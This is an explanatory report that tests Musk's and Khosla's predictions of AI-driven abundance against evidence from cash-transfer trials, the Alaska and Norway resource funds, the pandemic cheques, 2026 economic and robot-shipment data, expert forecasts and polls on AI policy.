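In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month and let them keep the money if they found work. The state picked them at random and did not let them refuse, which avoided the usual problem that volunteers differ from everyone else. The payment was about as large as the benefit it replaced, so people who stayed unemployed had little extra to spend, and the trial provides almost no evidence about spending. The payment instead increased the reward for taking a job. Economists who analysed the trial calculated that the effective tax on starting full-time work fell by 23 percentage points.

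The payment had surprisingly little effect on employment. In the first year, recipients worked no more than other unemployed people. In the second, they worked 78 days on average, six more than the control group, but the government had tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefit that year, so nobody knows how much of the gap came from the payment. In a survey, recipients reported better health and less stress than the control group, and rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group responded.

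The charity GiveDirectly has paid for much larger trials in rural Kenya. In the first, about 10,500 poor households each received a single payment of around $1,000, roughly three-quarters of a year's spending. Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) chose at random which of 653 villages would get the money, and measured prices in local markets as well as household spending. The price data matter for Musk's proposal because a trial that pays a few people in a big city can't show whether paying everyone would push up prices.

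During the period of heaviest payments, the money equalled more than 15% of the local economy, yet prices rose by only about 0.1%. A year and a half after the payments, recipients were spending about 13% more than people in comparison villages. Their neighbours who had received nothing were too, because much of the money reached them through their shops and wages. Recipients did not work noticeably less. Egger and colleagues think prices stayed down because local businesses had time to spare. For example, a grain miller who spends half the day waiting for customers can serve twice as many without buying another mill.

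In 2025 several of the same researchers reported that 48% fewer babies died before their first birthday in households that received the money. An American family on $29,900 a year can usually get to a hospital to give birth, but a poor Kenyan family may not be able to pay for the trip.

GiveDirectly's other trial comes closest to a real basic income. It began in 2018 and covers every adult in the villages that receive money. Some villages get about $22.50 a month per person for 12 years, others got the same for two years, and a third group received about $500 at once. After two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that people worked as much as before, but more of them had moved from wage labour into their own small businesses. People promised 12 years of payments started more businesses than those promised two, even though both had received the same amount by then. When the pandemic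 hit in 2020, recipients were somewhat less likely to go hungry, fall ill or be depressed.

### Paying workers who lost out to AI

The first cash pilot for people who have lost pay or jobs to AI began in March 2026. Two American nonprofits run the pilot, called AI Dividend, and Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* reports that it pays 25 to 50 people $1,000 a month. The organisers started with $300,000, enough to pay 25 people for a year, and hoped to distribute $3 million in 2026 by pressing AI companies to contribute. BIEN (2026), an international network that promotes basic income, objected to calling it a "basic income" because it goes only to selected workers and so isn't universal.

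Google has helped fund other pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that pay about $1,300 a month for a year. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), Eli Tan, a New York Times reporter who followed some recipients, described parents who could take their children to an amusement park for the first time. Within three months, one mother, Ms. Weeks, was also supporting her own mother and sister, who had no income either. Tan's interviews describe what the money meant to recipients, but they can't show what would have happened without it.

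No pilot has yet tested payments that replace most people's wages, which is what Musk and Khosla expect. When the OpenResearch trial began, 58% of participants had jobs, and the $1,000 a month added to their pay. Donors supplied the money, so nobody in Texas or Illinois paid higher taxes for it. Paying every American that much would cost $3.7 trillion a year, or half the federal budget, according to a comment in Semafor. That is more than six times what Khosla expects his two taxes to raise.

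The payments were also temporary. A 30-year-old who knows the money will stop in three years has a good reason to keep her job, so a permanent payment might reduce work by more than the trials suggest. In the OpenResearch trial, the reduction in work did grow over time. If Musk is right, though, this is the least important of the results, because an economy of robots wouldn't need the lost hours.

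A more serious question for Musk is whether people could live happily without jobs. In a trial in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) offered some Rohingya refugees paid work and gave others the same amount of money for doing almost nothing. The workers' mental well-being improved substantially more. Two-thirds of them were then willing to keep working for free for a while, even when they could have had cash instead. Most of their neighbours were out of work too, so the difference can't be due only to the shame of being the only one without a job. But a refugee camp offers very little else to do, whereas Musk's universal high income is supposed to pay for hobbies, travel and much more.

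### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Minton Beddoes used the Alaska Permanent Fund as her model when she asked Musk about giving ordinary Americans some of his equity. Alaskans set it up in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income, and the first deposit was $734,000. It has grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), or about $124,000 for each resident. Every year the state pays the same dividend to nearly everyone who lives there, including children.

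Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividends began. The share of people with jobs did not change, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people probably did work less, but that everyone spent the money in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more staff. Jobs held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere, which fits this explanation. The result is encouraging for a payment introduced today, but the extra spending would not create restaurant jobs once robots did that work.

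Alaska's dividend has been hard to protect. State law sets a formula for it, but Governor Bill Walker abandoned that in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled a year later that legislators could ignore the formula because it is not in the constitution. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, proposed the full amount under the formula in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature rejected it every time, Juneau Independent reported.

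In 2026 the formula would have given each Alaskan about $3,800. In April the Alaska House approved $1,500 instead (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). The final budget cut this to $1,000, plus $200 to help with energy bills. Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) puts the number of recipients at nearly 600,000, so the $1,000 dividends cost the state about a sixth of the $3.8 billion it received from the fund. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, worth about $3,300 in 2025 money according to Juneau Empire's *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee*.

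The cut came when Alaska had plenty of money. War in Iran had pushed the price of the state's oil above $100 a barrel, and "We are absolutely swimming in money," complained Will Stapp, a Republican legislator, in the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*. The House voted 21 to 19 to spend most of the windfall on schools, infrastructure and other services. Alaska has no state income or sales tax, and the fund supplies more than 60% of its general budget. Paying larger dividends therefore leaves legislators less to spend on services such as schools, unless they save less or introduce a tax.

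Schools benefit ordinary Alaskans too, so the majority was still sharing the oil money, but schools and dividends favour different people. *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026) quotes an Alaskan economist who calls the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". A family of four lost more than $10,000 whether it earned $40,000 or $400,000. Keithley campaigns for larger dividends and thinks 80% of families would do better if the state raised the money in other ways.

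If AI eliminated most wages and the taxes on them, the federal government could be in Alaska's position. A fund or a tax on capital would have to pay for both the army and the cash payments, and Congress would argue every year over how to divide the money.

### Norway and the oil states

Norway's fund is worth about $2 trillion, far more per person than Alaska's, and it pays nobody a dividend. The government spends roughly the fund's expected return after inflation, which it estimates at 3% a year. That money covers about a quarter of the government's budget.

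| | Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Fund per resident | $124,000 | about $350,000 |
| Sent to the government each year, per resident | $5,100 | about $10,000 |
| Dividend per recipient in 2026 | $1,000 | none |

Norwegians receive the money from their country's wealth fund as healthcare, education and pensions, and they still pay high taxes. Those taxes are probably one reason the fund has lasted. They give politicians who want to spend more another source of revenue, and voters who pay for most of the budget themselves have reason to watch how the government spends it.

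Khosla likes the Norwegian model, but it would be hard to copy with AI. Norway claimed the oil under its seabed before anyone had found it, and it taxes oil companies' profits at 78%. The companies accept these terms because they can't move the oil. AI companies already belong to their shareholders and can build their next data centre abroad. Size is another obstacle, since a fund worth $350,000 for every American would need about $120 trillion, around two-thirds of everything American households own.

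Most oil states have not done nearly as well. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian (2003) estimated that Nigeria earned about $350 billion from oil between 1965 and 2000, while the share of Nigerians living on less than a dollar a day rose from 36% to nearly 70%. They suggested paying the oil money directly to citizens so that officials could not waste it. Oil made Equatorial Guinea rich on paper in the 1990s, but most people stayed poor, a pattern economists call the resource curse. French courts later convicted the president's son of laundering embezzled public money.

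The usual explanation is that the countries that escaped the resource curse already had governments their citizens could control. Norway was an established democracy with competent tax officials when the oil came in. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik (2006) found that resource wealth slowed growth in countries with weak legal institutions but not in countries with strong ones. Researchers disagree more over whether oil also makes governments less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross argues that it does, because rulers who live on oil revenue don't need taxpayers' consent. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and concluded that many oil dictatorships were already dictatorships before they had oil.

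If institutions matter most, Khosla has reason to be hopeful, because the United States would already have courts and elections when abundance arrived. But dependence on AI revenue could gradually weaken those institutions if Ross is right.

Rulers can also share wealth without sharing power. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens secure public jobs and generous benefits without letting them vote the rulers out. But close to nine in ten residents are foreigners, mostly workers, who receive very little of this. When Iran cut subsidies for fuel and bread in late 2010, it began paying almost its whole population about $45 a month, worth 29% of the median household's income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018) found no sign that the payments made people work less. The government kept the payment fixed in rials while prices rose many times over, until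 it was worth very little.

### The pandemic cheques

In 2020 and 2021 the US government sent most adults three payments of $1,200, $600 and $1,400, totalling about $800 billion. It borrowed the money, and the Federal Reserve bought government bonds equal to about half of the new federal debt. That makes the payments the nearest any large country has come to following Musk's advice to just issue people cheques. The Senate approved the law for the first round by 96 votes to 0, and money began reaching bank accounts about two weeks after the law passed.

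The cheques and other relief helped bring the poverty rate down to 7.8% in 2021, on the Census Bureau measure that counts such payments. The rate rose to 12.4% when the relief ended. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber (2020) found that people spent about 40% of the first cheque and used the rest to save or pay off debts. Households therefore had money left over when shops and restaurants reopened.

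US inflation rose from 1.4% in January 2021 to 9.1% in June 2022. Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the San Francisco Fed compared the United States with other rich countries, most of which gave their citizens less, and estimated that government support added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. François de Soyres and colleagues put the figure at about 2.5 points. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard (2023) instead blamed most of the early surge on energy and food prices and on shortages of goods such as cars, whose makers could not get enough computer chips. The euro area had smaller stimulus programmes, but its inflation passed 10% in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine sharply raised gas prices.

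These explanations are partly compatible, since extra spending raises prices more when factories can't increase output. The estimates also cover the whole relief effort of about $5 trillion, including business loans and larger unemployment benefits, and cheques were only about a sixth of that. If the cheques raised prices in proportion to their cost, they added around half a percentage point, though the true figure could easily be higher because so much of the last round arrived as the economy was reopening.

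Musk could fairly say that the pandemic payments weren't a full test of his idea, because they came without the extra output he expects from robots. But the government would have to judge when output had grown enough to send out money without causing inflation, and in 2021 many economists inside and outside government wrongly expected inflation to be brief.

### Where the trials and the real cases agree and conflict

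The studies agree most that payments did not cause large numbers of people to leave their jobs, in Texas, Finland, Kenya, Alaska or Iran. They differ mainly in that Vivalt and colleagues measured a modest fall in work in the OpenResearch trial, while research in Alaska found none. The size of the payments may explain much of this difference, since the Alaskan dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year and the trial paid $12,000. Local spending could explain the rest, because paying 1,000 people scattered across two states won't create many jobs for their neighbours.

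Prices hardly moved in the Kenyan villages but rose more in the United States, even though the villages received far more money relative to their economy than American households got in cheques. The villages had idle mills and could bring in goods from the rest of the country, while the whole world was short of chips in 2021. Both cases support Musk's basic claim that new money is harmless when sellers can supply more goods.

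The trials and the real cases differ most in how reliable the payments are. OpenResearch promised three years of payments and made them. Alaska's legislators overrode their own formula, inflation eroded the value of Iran's payment, and the American cheques stopped after a year. Norway's fund, which has never promised anyone a cheque, has held up better than any of these.

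## How likely the change is by 2036

Cash payments can only distribute goods that exist, and Musk expects machines to make almost unlimited quantities of them within ten years. AI software is improving so quickly that it may well be able to do most office work by 2036. For physical work, his forecast depends on humanoid robots, which companies still build in small numbers and have barely begun to use for ordinary tasks. A large economic boom by 2036 is possible, but a "quasi-infinite economy" looks very unlikely.

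### Output, pay and prices at the end of 2026

The American economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the latest upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment, much of it in AI. An annualised rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, which it probably won't. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP*, shows an estimate of 2.9% for the current quarter. Some of the growth also comes from companies building data centres in the hope of abundance.

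For output to rise by 1,000%, as in Musk's example, the economy would have to grow by 27% a year from now until 2036. If it grows by only 3% a year until the end of 2031, it will then have to grow by 57% a year for five years. Even China, which could copy technology that richer countries already had, grew by only about 10% a year over three decades.

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better indicator of whether machines are replacing people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that it rose at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Over the whole year it rose 2.4%, well above the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 but only slightly above the average of 2.2% since 1947. In manufacturing, where robots should make the most difference, productivity fell by 0.1% over the year.

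The labour share in the same release fits Khosla's fears well. Workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation over the year, less than a third as fast as productivity, while non-financial companies' profit per unit of output rose 18.7%. Bunn and Muresiano's claim that the split between workers and owners has been roughly stable for a century is hard to defend on this measure. But the labour share was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century and had already fallen a long way before AI chatbots came into use, so AI can't have caused most of the decline.

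Mass unemployment hasn't arrived. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the unemployment rate at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. But *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) points out that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. If all of those people had stayed and failed to find work, the rate would be about 4.6%, roughly where it was before. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI, so for now AI is creating some factory jobs.

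Prices are moving away from Musk's prediction. They rose 22% over five years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*. That is about 4% a year. Cameron (2026) reported in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* that they rose 0.4% in October alone, more than analysts expected.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* calculated that using a model as good as the original ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a fall of more than 99%. This hardly affects the cost of living because people spend so little on AI. An average American household spends about $78,000 a year, so if a $20 monthly subscription became free, the household would save 0.3%. Most people won't notice a change in their cost of living until AI makes other things cheap, such as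 medical care and housing.

### What software could do without robots

AI models can already do much of the work people do at a computer. This year they have solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress by their "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes on half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the horizon on its mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. At this pace, it would reach about 270 hours in another year, or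 nearly seven working weeks, and 2,700 hours in two years, which is more than a year of full-time work.

An employer can't replace an accountant with a model that gets her work right only half the time. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with answers that METR can check, while a lot of office work involves decisions that are hard to score, such as which client to put first. METR finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these limitations are reasons to expect a delay of some years, but probably not decades.

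Employers have adopted AI more slowly than the models have improved. Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year but only 16% use it every day. New technology often takes a long time to bring large benefits. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but American factories gained little from electric motors until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around the motors. AI should spread faster because using a chatbot doesn't require a new building. Khosla acknowledges in his essay that adoption may lag behind the technology, "much like the flat part of an exponential curve".

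By Musk's own estimate, software would raise world output by only 20% to 30%, even if employers adopted it everywhere. Spread over ten years, that would add roughly 2 to 3 percentage points to annual growth, which is close to Khosla's forecast that American growth might rise from 2% to between 4% and 6%.

Most economists who have published estimates expect less. Acemoglu, who dared Musk to pledge his fortune, calculated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise American output by about 1% over ten years. He assumed that companies could profitably use AI for 4.6% of all work and that this would cut the total cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66%, and extra investment brings the rise in output to about 1%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that output would rise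 by 1.5% by 2035. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years.

| Forecast | Extra output after about ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 1% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 1.5% |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 7% |
| Musk, AI without robots | 20% to 30% |
| Khosla, growth of 4% to 6% instead of 2% | 21% to 47% |
| Musk's example of a 1,000% rise by 2036 | about 800% |

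Acemoglu's method is sensible, but his inputs now look much too low. He made the estimate when models could manage only short tasks. If AI could instead halve the cost of half of all work, his multiplication would give 25%, in the middle of Musk's range. (The method is meant for small changes, so this is only a rough guide.) Musk's estimate for software is therefore quite reasonable. Robots would have to supply the difference between that estimate and the last row of the table.

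Some researchers take such rapid growth seriously. Tom Davidson of the foundation Open Philanthropy argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that world output might plausibly grow by more than 30% a year at some point this century. He reasoned that machines able to do all work could build more machines, which would do more work, including the research that improves them. This would require AI that can replace people at nearly everything, and he considered growth by 2100. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation over 20 years, growth eventually reaches 18% a year, well below 27%.

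### How many robots there are and what they do

Companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to the market research firm Counterpoint, cited in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Nobody knows the exact number, and estimates for the first half of the year differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one count of 19,100, Counterpoint's 22,000 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Another Chinese industry report puts China's shipments in the same period above 40,000, or 97% of the world total (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). All of these numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 90 million cars and trucks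 built worldwide each year.

Many of the robots are used to entertain and greet people. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). A photograph in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) shows a robot from AgiBot, the largest maker, demonstrating a tea ceremony at a theme park.

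Yu (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* that factory use is growing too. The jobs are narrow, though. In 2025 the American company Figure said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina, working about 1,250 hours over 11 months. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a trial. These jobs are among the easiest in a car factory because the same parts arrive in the same place all day.

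Musk's own robot, Optimus, is behind several of its rivals. Tesla has installed most of a production line in California designed to build a million of the robots a year. Musk told investors in October that reaching this rate would take at least another year. He now expects to deliver the first robots to outside customers around the end of 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla also plans a line in Texas that would eventually build 10 million a year.

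Tesla doesn't publish how many Optimus robots it makes. In its third-quarter results, it announced the first production-quality robots but left the space for capacity blank and gave no orders or revenue (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). A month earlier, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) had reported output of several hundred a week, around 2% or 3% of the line's intended rate. Lambert also reported that the hands break, suppliers can't keep up, and the AI can't apply what it has learned to new tasks.

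The hand is hard to build because the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough to withstand constant wear, and, as Musk pointed out, robots don't heal. Training the robots is also hard because Tesla has no fleet of them collecting data, as it does with its customers' cars. It therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just for training.

Musk's economics depend heavily on how long robots last. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year on revenue of about $300 million, so they cost at most about $31,000 each on average. At that price, a robot that works 20 hours a day for three years costs less than $1.50 an hour, before electricity and repairs. If it wears out after a month, the failure Musk told investors Tesla must prevent, it costs about $50 an hour, and most employers would be better off hiring a person.

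### A million robots among eight billion people

The million humanoid robots that Khosla first predicted for 2034 would make a successful industry but change very few people's lives. There would be one robot for every 8,000 people. A robot running 20 hours a day works about as many hours as three or four full-time workers, so a million would add around 0.1% to the world's workforce of roughly 3.6 billion.

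Khosla now expects a billion robots by the mid-2030s. If each worked as well as a person, they would double the world's workforce. Output might then double, if there were enough factories, energy and materials for them to use.

Even that would not give Musk his elevenfold increase, which would take about 10 billion robots on the same assumptions. At a conference in Saudi Arabia in October 2024, Musk predicted at least 10 billion humanoid robots, but by 2040. He could object that robots directed by a superhuman AI would achieve much more per hour than people do, and eventually they might. In his conversation with Isaacson, he imagined them building on the Moon and making the economy a million times larger. But today's robots are slower than people at most jobs.

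The table starts from shipments of about 54,000 robots in 2026, assuming that fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's. It does not account for robots that wear out.

| Growth in yearly shipments | Shipped in 2036 | Total shipped by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 56% a year | 4.5 million | 13 million |
| Doubling every year | 55 million | 110 million |
| About 2.5 times every year | 600 million | 1 billion |
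| About 3.2 times every year | 7 billion | 10 billion |

The first row uses the rate at which world sales of electric cars grew between 2012 and 2022, from about 120,000 to more than 10 million. That was one of the fastest expansions of any large manufactured product. If humanoids matched it, there would be about one robot for every 600 people in 2036, and they would reach Khosla's original million around 2031, three years early.

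Humanoid shipments are currently growing much faster than that. They nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and if they kept quadrupling at that pace, the billionth robot would arrive in 2033, but it is much easier to quadruple from a few thousand than from 100 million. To reach a total of a billion by the end of 2036, companies would have to build more than six times as many robots that year as the world now builds cars and trucks, and each robot would need motors, gears and hands. Tesla's Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk says the part in shortest supply will limit how many the company can make.

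### What forecasters expect

Surveys of experts give later dates than either man, although the dates depend heavily on the question asked. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. "Top" meant better than 90% of the people in that occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

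This is weaker evidence against Khosla's prediction than it seems, because he predicts only that AI will be able to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, which is much easier to achieve. AI could do the work of an average lawyer, accountant and engineer for years while a single remaining profession delayed the date. The result is a bigger problem for Musk, because the abundance he predicts also depends on physical work such as plumbing, farming and building, which the question didn't cover.

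For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and found that forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation instead, they gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation is only a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers evidently hadn't worked out a consistent view, so their medians deserve less trust than the precise years suggest.

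Forecasters have also tended to underestimate how fast AI will improve. The date for tasks in Grace's surveys moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

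The best argument for taking 2036 seriously is that if AI takes over most AI research in the next few years, it may solve the problems that now hold robots back, including how to learn a new task from a few examples. It could also design better robot hands and the factories to make them. Cautious predictions about AI software have repeatedly been wrong, and METR's measurements show no sign of a slowdown.

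But a better design still has to go into production. Someone has to open the copper mine, connect the power and test the hand for a year to see whether it lasts. AI can shorten many of these steps with simulation and better planning, but it can't skip them all. Even if AI solved robot learning completely, shipments would have to more than triple annually from half a million in 2030 to give the world a billion robots by the end of 2036. So the date looks much more doubtful for robots than for software, even to someone who expects AI to surpass people soon.

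### How their earlier predictions turned out

Both men have been making predictions with specific dates for long enough that some can be checked. Most of Musk's predictions in the table come from Geekweek's *Pieniądze przestaną istnieć do 2036 r. Elon Musk zapowiada raj bez pracy*. "Late" means the predicted event happened after its date, and "not yet" means it still hasn't happened.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Result by December 2026 |
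|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: first person on Mars | 2011 | 2023 at the latest | Not yet |
| Musk: fully self-driving cars | 2015 | 2018 | Late, as a small taxi service |
| Musk: calling a Tesla from across the country | 2016 | 2018 | Not yet |
| Musk: over a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Not yet |
| Musk: several thousand Optimus robots | 2025 | 2025 | Late |
| Khosla: radiologists obsolete | 2017 | 2022 | Not yet |
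| Khosla: a million humanoid robots | 2024 | 2034 | Open, ahead of schedule |
| Khosla: AI able to do 80% of most expert jobs | 2025 | 2030 | Open |

Of the six predictions that have come due, none came true on time, two came true late and four haven't yet. The robotaxi forecast missed by the most. In May 2026, Tesla had 42 driverless taxis registered in Texas, while its rival Waymo had 577. Tesla's service has grown quickly since. According to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), it began using the Cybercab, a car built to be a robotaxi, in Austin in September, and its taxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver by the end of that month. Tesla also has 1.74 million customers who pay for a version of its self-driving system that they have to supervise.

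This list is partly unfair to Musk, because journalists collect his failures and he has also met some targets. In 2014 Tesla set a target of building 500,000 cars a year by 2020, and it built about 510,000, although it missed the earlier date of 2018 that Musk set in 2016. In 2017 he promised to build a huge battery in South Australia within 100 days or charge nothing, and he finished on time. His companies already knew how to do both jobs. He has done much worse when someone still had to invent the important part, as with self-driving cars, and abundance by 2036 needs several such inventions.

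Musk's record suggests doubting his dates more than his ideas. A man on X said Musk is often right in the end but 10 to 15 years early, and he had a point. Driverless Teslas took about eleven years instead of the three Musk predicted. A delay in the same proportion would put the end of money in the early 2060s, though one example is too little to base a date on.

Only one of Khosla's predictions has come due, which is too few to judge him by. He was right about AI with money at stake, having invested in OpenAI three years before ChatGPT. He was wrong about radiologists, even though AI did become good at reading scans. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa reported that American regulators had approved more than 700 AI products for radiology, yet hospitals were offering a record number of training places and radiologists earned $520,000 a year on average. Radiologists spend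 only about a third of their time interpreting images. Hospitals order more scans when reading them gets quicker, and regulators and insurers usually still want a doctor to sign the report.

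## What voters want and what politicians have proposed

Many Americans want more rules that restrict AI, like those that require doctors to sign radiology reports, and politicians have begun to respond. By December 2026, members of Congress had written several serious bills to restrict AI and at least one to share out the money it makes. None has become law, but the bills to restrict AI are much more likely to pass.

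### Too fast for most people

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% called it too fast and 8% too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans.

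Other polls give figures between about 50% and 71%, depending on who answers and what the choices are. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said so in February. The AP-NORC poll found the same percentage, but 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about 65% in the AP-NORC poll. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of voters in which the figure was only half. Hardly anyone in these polls wants AI to advance faster.

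Khosla's main reason for developing AI quickly is the race with China, which doesn't seem to persuade many voters. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording probably raised support for the careful option, since few people will say they are against being careful. But in the AP-NORC poll, which asked about each goal separately, slightly less than half of adults thought competing with China was very important, while about 8 in 10 said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

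Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, said he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. His biggest worry about AI is that people, including him, could lose their jobs to it. In March, 7 in 10 Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

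In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience, people expected AI to bring economic growth without more jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). In the May YouGov poll, people thought high earners and technology giants would benefit and low-paid workers would be at risk, according to TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. These expectations are close to what Khosla predicts for a country that adopts AI and does nothing else.

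Opinions about AI can change quickly when people are told what it would cost them. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of people supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. The poll didn't test a data centre that saved people money, as those in Loudoun County have done by paying so much property tax. Fairly small payments might win over some opponents.

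### Cheques, taxes and ownership in the polls

CSAIP, an organisation that develops policies for sharing AI's gains, ran the largest recent survey of such policies with Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. They tested 79 economic policies on 56,000 people. Respondents read a short argument for a policy and another against it, then had to choose between supporting and opposing it. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the policies had more supporters than opponents.

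Voters most liked help for workers, including retraining and compensation for those who lose out to automation. They also liked making AI companies pay. Taxes, public ownership and income support, which would include a basic income, were noticeably less popular than help for workers. CSAIP thinks people are least familiar with the taxes and ownership schemes. Khosla expects retraining to stop helping, although it was one of the voters' favourites.

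Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 had majority support. Subtracting these from the totals shows that 30 of the 31 policies that didn't mention AI also had majority support. The two groups contain different policies, so the word "AI" may not be the reason support was lower. Still, a politician might win more support by calling a payment a tax credit than by calling it an AI dividend.

A forced choice also makes opinions look firmer than they are. Someone who has just heard of a sovereign wealth fund for the first time counts as a supporter or an opponent, even though a month of television advertisements could change her mind. CSAIP acknowledges that its one-sentence arguments give only a first impression of how a policy would fare.

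Older polls on basic income found Americans almost evenly split. In 2020, Pew asked about paying every adult citizen $1,000 a month whether or not they worked, and 45% were in favour. In 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University asked about a basic income as a way to help people who lose their jobs to AI, and 48% supported it. Fewer than half of those supporters would pay higher taxes for it themselves, but about four in five wanted the companies that benefit from AI to pay more.

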